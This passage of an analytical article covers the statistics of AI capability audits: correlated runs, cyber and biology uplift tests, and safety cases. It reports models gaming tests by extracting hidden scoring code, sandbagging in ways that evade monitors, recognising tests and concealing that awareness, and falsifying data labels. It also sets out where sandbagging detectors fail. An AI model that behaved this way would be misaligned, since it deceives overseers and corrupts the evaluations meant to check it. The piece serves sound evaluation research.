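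A standard correction shrinks the number of runs to account for this. If testers run each task m times, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The correlation is 0 if one run says nothing about another run of the same task, and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. Suppose the model fails all ten runs of each of 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 5%. This assumes that the 30 tasks are unrelated to each other and that the same correlation applies to all of them. The correction is also only approximate. The beta-binomial model, another common way to describe such data, puts the limit at about 3.4%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

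The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. A test in which every attempt fails can't confirm it, because correlation can't be estimated from results that don't vary. Auditors could estimate it from models that solve some of the same tasks. GPT-5's results imply a correlation of roughly two thirds, if it succeeded about half the time on the tasks with mixed results.

Developer A's auditors planned 20 runs on each of ten practice networks. The table compares their plan with the 30-task test, assuming that every run fails.

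| Correlation between runs of one task | 30 tasks, 10 runs each: equivalent runs | Limit | 10 networks, 20 runs each: equivalent runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 10 | 26% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs on each of the ten networks would give only as much information as 20 independent runs. If the auditors instead built 20 networks and ran each ten times, the limit would fall from 15% to about 8% at the same computing cost. However, building a network costs more than attacking it. If they cut the plan to five networks to save money, the limit would rise to 27%.

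Repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal that the model solves a particular network one time in 20, and an attacker who finds such a network can keep trying.

### What a larger sample can't repair

These limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set correctly. Testers can predict a similar score on further questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from it, so applying the prediction to them requires a separate argument that the questions resemble the attacks.

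An agent's average score on a test can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research work on their own. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The same agents would average 52% on a test with equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, and about 74% if nine tenths of those tasks were monitoring. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but the differences are large enough to show that the choice of tasks matters.

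A proxy task can also fail to measure the ability at all. Suppose Developer A's auditors use a practice network whose login server crashes whenever the model scans it. The model fails all 10,000 runs, and the formula gives a limit of 0.03% on its success rate. That limit is correct for this broken network, but the best hacker in the world would get the same one. More runs would lower the limit without making the practice network any more like a hospital's.

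Medical reviewers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The formula uses only the number of patients, so model auditors have to answer the other questions from the logs.

### Sixteen steps out of 32

The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished.

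Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The interval assumes independent runs and applies only to The Last Ones, because ten attempts on one network can't show how results vary between networks.

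The count of finished attacks is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 combined runs succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average, 22 against 16 for Opus 4.6. But three of its runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. A hard stretch in the middle of the network, with easier steps after it, might explain this pattern.

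Partial progress matters because, in a long attack, small improvements at each step can produce a sudden jump in the number of finished runs. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes only 3.4% of its runs and has a 71% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of its runs, and at 98% it finishes 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. An auditor who scored only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same score as a model that couldn't find the first machine, even though the sixteen steps it completed were a much better warning of what came next.

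In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in three. The confidence interval for six successes in ten attempts is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the April result. There is clearer evidence of improvement on the other practice network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, while the April version had never completed it.

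The April failure on Cooling Tower also shows how a test can leave an ability unmeasured. AISI warned at the time that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some runs beyond that point would test that ability.

Successes on these networks are also limited evidence, because the networks have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, which is reason enough for a hospital with poor security to worry. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

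### A biology trial with too few successes

It is also easy to read too much into failures in trials with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, and nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

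The main measure was whether people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

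The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance would require roughly four times as many participants.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in the study, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying RNA. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing that few participants had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it draws on much more evidence than the nine successes alone.

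Again, partial progress was more informative than the final count. The researchers tracked how many participants reached each of 22 steps within four of the tasks, and the group with models had the higher rate on 21 of them. In the cell task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The researchers analyzed several tasks and had two ways of choosing whom to include, so one significant result could still be luck.

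Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who completed complex procedures. That is a little too confident for the main measure, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling and so can't rule out a substantial effect. Their combined estimate supports the narrower claim that the average effect on a single task was probably less than a factor of 2.6. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success could do. The trial also doesn't show that the models are dangerous, because its interval includes the possibility that they had no effect or even made the participants' work worse.

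Applying the result to a real attacker would be even less certain. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous project. They may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Better models have appeared since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice using models. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

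### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test also can't set an upper limit on a model's ability if the model passes almost everything. METR measures software skill by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model on a large set of tasks, fits a curve to its chance of success as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

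METR needs tasks on both sides of that crossing to locate it. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its horizon of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

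The zero-success formula also works in reverse, and it shows that passing a handful of long tasks proves little. If a model passes all five, the lower limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. This treats the tasks as a random sample of long tasks and counts each only once, however often METR repeats it. AISI has the same problem with its narrow cyber tests, because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, but six successes can't rule out a true rate of 61% on similar tasks. AISI wants to find the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%, and six tasks are too few to show that.

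AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models fail more often, because their success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. This method is reasonable for comparing models over time, but not for setting an upper bound on their capabilities in an audit.

METR has since added harder tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take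 a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse when success required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. How much this shows depends on how many designs the models submitted. If they had submitted ten independent designs, the rate at which they produce useful ones could still be as high as 26%. Judging usefulness also leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a program runs.

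### When a success is a cheat

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the number of runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its older set of tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

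| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Each rule has a defect. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows, because it didn't try for long enough. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it avoided. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its competitors may well be right, but it was based mainly on the general trend and on other test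 scores, which OpenAI supplied, rather than on this test.

METR suspects that the prompts and the exact task wording also affect how often models cheat. Testers could therefore reduce cheating by stating more clearly what they forbid, but they would then be testing the model under different instructions.

In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of hacking ability. Suppose Developer A's model reaches the fictional patient records through a software flaw that the auditors didn't know their practice network had. The auditors should count this as a completed attack, because a criminal would use any flaw that works. If the model instead reads the answer from the auditors' scoring program, it has broken into a computer it was supposed to leave alone, but it hasn't attacked the practice network. If this happens in five of 200 runs and the other 195 are ordinary failures, the auditors could report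 either no successes or five. They should repeat those five runs with the scoring program out of the model's reach, and publish both the original count and the new one.

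## Models that underperform or recognise a test

When auditors calculate limits from failed runs, they assume that the model was trying to succeed. If Developer A's model is deliberately underperforming on the practice networks, more runs of the same kind won't reveal it. METR had to decide how to score a model that cheated to get a better result. Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because the logs may contain only ordinary-looking mistakes.

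Testers can reduce weak elicitation with better prompts and tools, but a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may still fail. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't lower a score by itself, but it could allow a model to fail a task on the auditors' network and later succeed at the same task on a hospital's network.

A model's scores can mislead in this way even if the model isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe other causes. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing openly and end up with one that gives poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities.

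### Underperformance on request and unprompted

Plenty of evidence shows that models can underperform when told to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then told them what score to aim for. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform. The result partly reflects obedience, since a model that hits a low target on request is following instructions.

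Researchers can also train a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless a secret trigger appears in its input. Because the trigger restores the ability, they can prove that the model had it even when performing badly. Such models are useful for testing detection methods, but they don't show whether ordinary training ever produces this behaviour.

There is much less evidence of models underperforming without being asked to. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, reviews two cases. In experiments from 2024, testers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus no goal, but both models appear to have underperformed to serve one they had acquired in training. In a later study, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best but let it find a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. It solved two thirds of 30 school-level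 maths problems, and all 30 in two runs after the researchers added random noise to its weights. It also returned to full performance when they deleted a phrase about monitoring from its instructions.

Both cases come from scenarios that researchers designed to tempt a model, and 30 problems is a small sample. The results suggest that models can underperform without being instructed to, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary capability tests.

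In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by the models of the day, though they offered no strong assurance. Their view is less reassuring now because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can underperform on request in ways that evade even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, so the result is evidence of what Astra can do but little evidence of what it does unprompted.

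### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, of AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the most thorough test of detection methods in December 2025. In this game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to find out which models underperformed and on which tasks. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, and it wasn't allowed to compare them with each other or with their originals. It could compare each one with a small model it knew was normal.

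The red team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless a secret trigger was present. With the trigger, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task. The other three models were benign, meaning they scored no more than five points below their originals, but they had odd habits or were built in odd ways that might attract suspicion. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag hacking. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that Cedar and Oak were each sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any benign model was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear.

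The blue team did much worse in the final game than in a trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours on the trial, it caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it underperformed, before it could train the models | After it could train them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
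| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' internal activity. Of the five models, it judged only Oak correctly, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its success with Oak was partly luck, because it was more confident that Oak underperformed on reasoning, where it didn't, than on hacking, where it did. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it judged two correctly. Accusing all five of underperforming would have done equally well. The rules rewarded extreme confidence, so the percentages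 the team gave probably exaggerate what it believed.

The table below covers each method, including three that the researchers tried only after the game, when they already knew the answers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features that people can try to label.

| Method | Hits | Misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
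| Reading transcripts | Suspicious failures by Oak when it used tools | Found nothing on Cedar; false alarms on Baobab and Yew |
| Varying the prompt | Oak gained 8 points on hacking | Cedar gained less than Yew; unrelated prompts also raised benign models' scores |
| Getting the model to incriminate itself | None | Sandbaggers did so no more often than benign models |
| Probes for deception | High readings on Cedar across many tasks | Failed on Oak; false alarms from Baobab's double negatives and on Maple |
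| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Cedar on hacking and on noughts and crosses | Missed Cedar on reasoning; missed Oak |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Restored Cedar's full performance and, after the game, Oak's | Baobab gained 10 points on science questions; most models learned to beat the noughts-and-crosses program |
| Training on a different task | Cedar gained 17 points on hacking | Oak gained nothing; the normal small model gained as much as 10 points |
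| Training away refusals | None | Most scores fell |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Somewhat larger gains where models underperformed | Gains elsewhere too |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Features linked to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers | A refusal feature was also prominent in the unaltered original |

False alarms were as damaging as misses. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts thought the model's score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the model the blue team used as its baseline, but it appeared larger, so the team expected it to perform better and mistook its genuine weakness for deliberate underperformance.

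Training on a correct example worked best. For each task, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. It used only one transcript to try to teach benign models as little as possible. This training raised Cedar's scores above the level its trigger unlocked. The team ran out of time to do the same for hacking. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. After the game, training on one hacking example raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The trigger had raised it by only 13, so the size of such a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back.

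Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train models on correct examples of the dangerous-capability tests themselves, to remove any sandbagging before relying on the scores. Removal is easier than detection because nobody has to decide whether a model's earlier, lower score came from deliberate underperformance or from weak elicitation. They still want better detection, since people need to know whether models are scheming, and they see a backup in methods that read models' internal activity.

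This advice suits claims that a model can't do something, but it is based on very few models. Cedar and Oak both derive from a single Llama model, and only one blue team played the final game, which is too few to calculate a detection rate. The red team also trained the underperformance in directly, as a reflex. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in what it writes, or resist training better than Cedar did.

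### Why a good imitation is hard to catch

Cedar got past the transcript readers because it made the mistakes of a real, weaker model. Mahran's general explanation, in his October 2026 preprint, starts from the idea that an evaluator can't grade a difference it doesn't perceive.

Let P(s) be what an agent, human or machine, perceives when it receives an input s. Two inputs s and s′ look the same to the agent when

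P(s) = P(s′)

If we sort all possible inputs into groups that look the same to the agent, we get its discrimination partition. One agent is at least as discerning as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives, and he derives a bound that works in one direction:

- If the examinee is at least as discerning as its evaluator, it can ignore its extra distinctions and behave exactly like an agent that never had them.
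- If the examinee merges two inputs that the evaluator separates, it has to give both the same reply. When no reply is acceptable for both, it fails at least one, provided the evaluator tries both.

Passing the evaluator's tests therefore shows that the examinee draws at least certain distinctions, and leaves open how many more it draws.

Mahran illustrates this with a judge who marks worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the answer, which partitions the solutions into ten pairs. In the test, the examinee receives a solution and must return one that looks the same to the judge.

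Suppose one examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, a second reads only the answer, and both always return a valid solution with the right digit. Both pass all 20 times, so the judge can't tell them apart. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3, so it gives the same reply to both digits and must fail on one of them. A judge who takes failure as a sign of concealment will accuse the third, which is weak but hiding nothing, and clear the first, which may be hiding its ability to read the reasoning.

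A second judge who does read the reasoning would help only if the first examinee cooperated. If it went on returning valid solutions, it would now fail on all ten flawed ones, exactly as the second examinee does, and would still appear to both judges to be unable to read reasoning. More generally, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly, in which case no behavioural test could distinguish them.

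Several assumptions limit how far this applies to a real audit. The theory treats perception as all or nothing and assumes no memory between questions. It shows that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a model could find it, would be inclined to use it, or would have enough information about the weaker model to copy it. A model can also tell inputs apart without being competent. A program that returns its input separates every input from every other and passes the judge's test, yet it can't solve anything. Mahran accepts that a language model able to copy its prompt therefore counts as maximally discerning, which means the second half of the bound would detect little.

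The paper is a preprint by a single author and contains no experiments of its own. Its central point is that nobody can tell two identical behaviours apart by observing them. This is close to a truism, but an auditor who plans to settle the matter by reading more transcripts needs to know it. It is harder to determine how closely real models can imitate weaker ones in practice, and Cedar is better evidence on that question than the theorem.

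### Changing the model or looking inside it

Mahran's bound applies to the replies of an unmodified model that imitates perfectly. Auditors can still look for imperfect imitation, modify the model, or examine something other than its replies.

The easiest check to run comes from psychologists, who use it to test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser would average 25 and would score 12 or less about once in 1,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, so their scores didn't fall below chance in the way the check requires.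 Auditors can look for that pattern too, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score. Neither check applies to a task such as a network attack, which has no list of options.

Comparing versions of a model takes little effort if the developer has kept them. If Developer A's model attacked networks better before its last round of training than after it, the auditors should ask why. The game didn't test this method because its rules banned comparison with the original models. It did show that a drop in scores can be ambiguous. The red team's training lowered Baobab's and Maple's hacking scores by about ten points without any intention to hide anything, and the researchers had no reliable way to confirm that a model had truly lost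 an ability. Comparison also fails if the ability and the underperformance arose in the same stage of training, since no earlier version would then do better.

Training on correct demonstrations has the best evidence behind it. Besides the auditing game, Mahran cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities of password-locked models. Auditors need permission to train the model, and enough time, which the blue team didn't have. For Developer A's model, human experts could create the demonstrations by attacking separate practice networks and recording each step. If the trained model then succeeds on the test networks, the auditors won't know whether it had been holding back or learned the skills from the demonstrations, so they should report the result separately from the ordinary runs.

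Sandbagging is hard to remove when nobody can write a correct demonstration, as with undiscovered types of software flaw. If the auditors can still recognise success, as they easily can on a practice network, they can use reinforcement learning instead. However, a sandbagging model could fail so consistently that it never earns a reward, which leaves the training nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking. When the auditors can't judge the results either, as in open-ended research, they have to train on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over, as it did with Cedar but not with Oak. A model could also perform well whenever it recognises training and hold back elsewhere. There is currently no dependable way to remove sandbagging for abilities of this kind.

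Adding noise to a model's weights requires no demonstrations. A little random damage may disable the underperformance before it disables the ability. Mahran reports that Tice and colleagues found a significant rise in scores in all 17 combinations of model and test when they had told the models to underperform. The result was much weaker in the auditing game, where the researchers divided the best score under noise by the normal score. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where it didn't, while they had typically seen about 2 for models that were simply told to underperform. The method also needs many runs. With five noise levels and four random draws at each, Developer A's 200 runs would become 4,000, or about $40,000 at AISI's average cost. Noise may also ruin a model's ability to carry out a long network attack before it disables the underperformance,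 because such an attack depends on many fragile steps.

Reading internal representations requires access to the weights and specialists who can interpret the results. Probes were the most informative method the blue team had before it could train the models, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. A probe also needs examples on which the model is known to be honest, and auditors can't be sure they have any from a suspect model. Mahran adds that getting the same probe reading for two different internal states doesn't show that the model treats them alike. A strong reading is therefore a reason to investigate, but a weak one doesn't establish that the model is honest.

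### How often models recognise a test

Most measurements of evaluation awareness count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, that it might be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Recent models often have higher rates.

| Setting | Model | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
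|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, 2026 | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind that simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

The settings differ too much for the figures to form a single trend, but within each setting Astra mentioned tests more often than the older model did. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on some measures. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 also voiced it more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, but Anthropic trusted its other measure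 more.

High rates of test recognition make good behaviour hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which some models took fewer covert actions because they recognised the test.

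Apollo said of GPT-5.6 Sol that less voiced awareness of being tested could mean either that the model is less aware or that its awareness is less visible, according to a passage quoted by the trade news site Forkast. Forkast concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness, which goes further than Apollo's statement. Newer models are, however, better able to control what they write in their reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something unrelated to the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and then gave the right answer. As far as OpenAI can tell, Astra can't yet do this when a task requires long reasoning, but OpenAI accepts in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques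 beyond reading the chain of thought.

Testers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI built its simulation from 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding models, and had each model continue from the same point. Another model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair. It chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the difference. Despite this realism, Astra showed signs of knowing it was in a test about 13 times as often as the models in the original traffic. Outside auditors would find the method hard to copy, because it requires records of real use that developers usually keep private. It also suits everyday coding better than cyberattacks, because testers can't let a model attack a working hospital, and a practice network will always lack something that a real one has. In AISI's simulated cyber tests,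 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in them.

### When a model says it is in a test

Suppose 80 of the 200 failed runs on Developer A's networks contain a remark such as "this is probably a practice network". The remark is true, and it shows that the model considered the possibility, but not that it failed on purpose. A capable model that was told to attack the network might well notice that the patients are fictional and still do its best. In the other 120 runs, the model may have suspected the same thing without writing it down.

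The auditors can first check whether the model gave up sooner in the 80 runs than in the rest. A difference would only be a clue, since getting stuck may itself lead the model to comment on its surroundings. OpenAI made a similar comparison for misbehaviour in its coding simulation. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown awareness. So voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's better record in the simulation, though unvoiced awareness still could.

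Auditors can learn more from an experiment in which they keep the task the same, change only the clues that it is a test, and see whether the success rate changes. For instance, they can replace obviously invented patient names or remove a line about scoring. Mistral Large's recovery after Tice and colleagues deleted one phrase is the kind of result they would look for. With access to the weights, auditors can also suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and little change elsewhere. Anthropic pointed out that the model may also use suspicion of a test to recognise real misuse, in which case the suppressed version would look worse than the released one.

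If changing the clues makes no difference, the auditors have some reason to think that awareness didn't cause the failures. If the model starts to succeed, Developer A's claim is false. If the auditors can't run the experiment, they should report the 80 remarks and give all 200 failures less weight. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its graders much like tests whose answers it saw in training.

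Awareness of a test doesn't weaken a success in the same way, because a model that reaches the fictional patient records can do so whether or not it believes they are real. Believing that an environment is simulated doesn't make a model safe either. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. Deployer B therefore shouldn't assume that its agent will be careful just because the hospital is real, since the agent may not believe that it is.

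## Arguing that a hazardous capability is absent

Suppose Developer A's model fails all 200 runs on the practice networks, and the auditors find no sign that it was holding back. Developer A wants to publish the claim that "our model cannot complete a multi-step network attack". That claim also depends on assumptions nobody tested, such as that the practice networks resemble a hospital's. A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out all the claims its conclusion depends on, with the evidence for each, to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes an inability argument if it argues there that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

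Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains how AI developers could use them. Readers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Besides listing the tests the system passed, the developer has to explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable. The developer also has to state the conditions under which this argument holds, such as who will have access and what would require a new safety case.

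### From the top claim to the test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk and divides that claim into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each.

The first step is to divide the overall risk into domains such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Outside reviewers should confirm that no major domain is missing and that risks that are acceptable individually don't add up to an unacceptable one.

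Goemans and colleagues then divide cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. The paper lists two "defeaters", or ways this part of the argument could fail. Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

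For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model "cannot uplift" the non-expert if, even with its help, they still perform below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning is weakened by the fact that tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for models, so a model might fail at an apprentice's routine work and still find a flaw that experts missed.

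The developer then chooses proxy tasks. In this example, they are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one about finding flaws and the other about exploiting them. To set the passing scores, the testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at, so outsiders should review the choice.

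The argument rests on the test results and on the claim that the testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires. The template lists two ways this claim could be false, weak elicitation and sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. That is no longer a safe assumption, because GPT-6 Astra can underperform on instruction without being detected.

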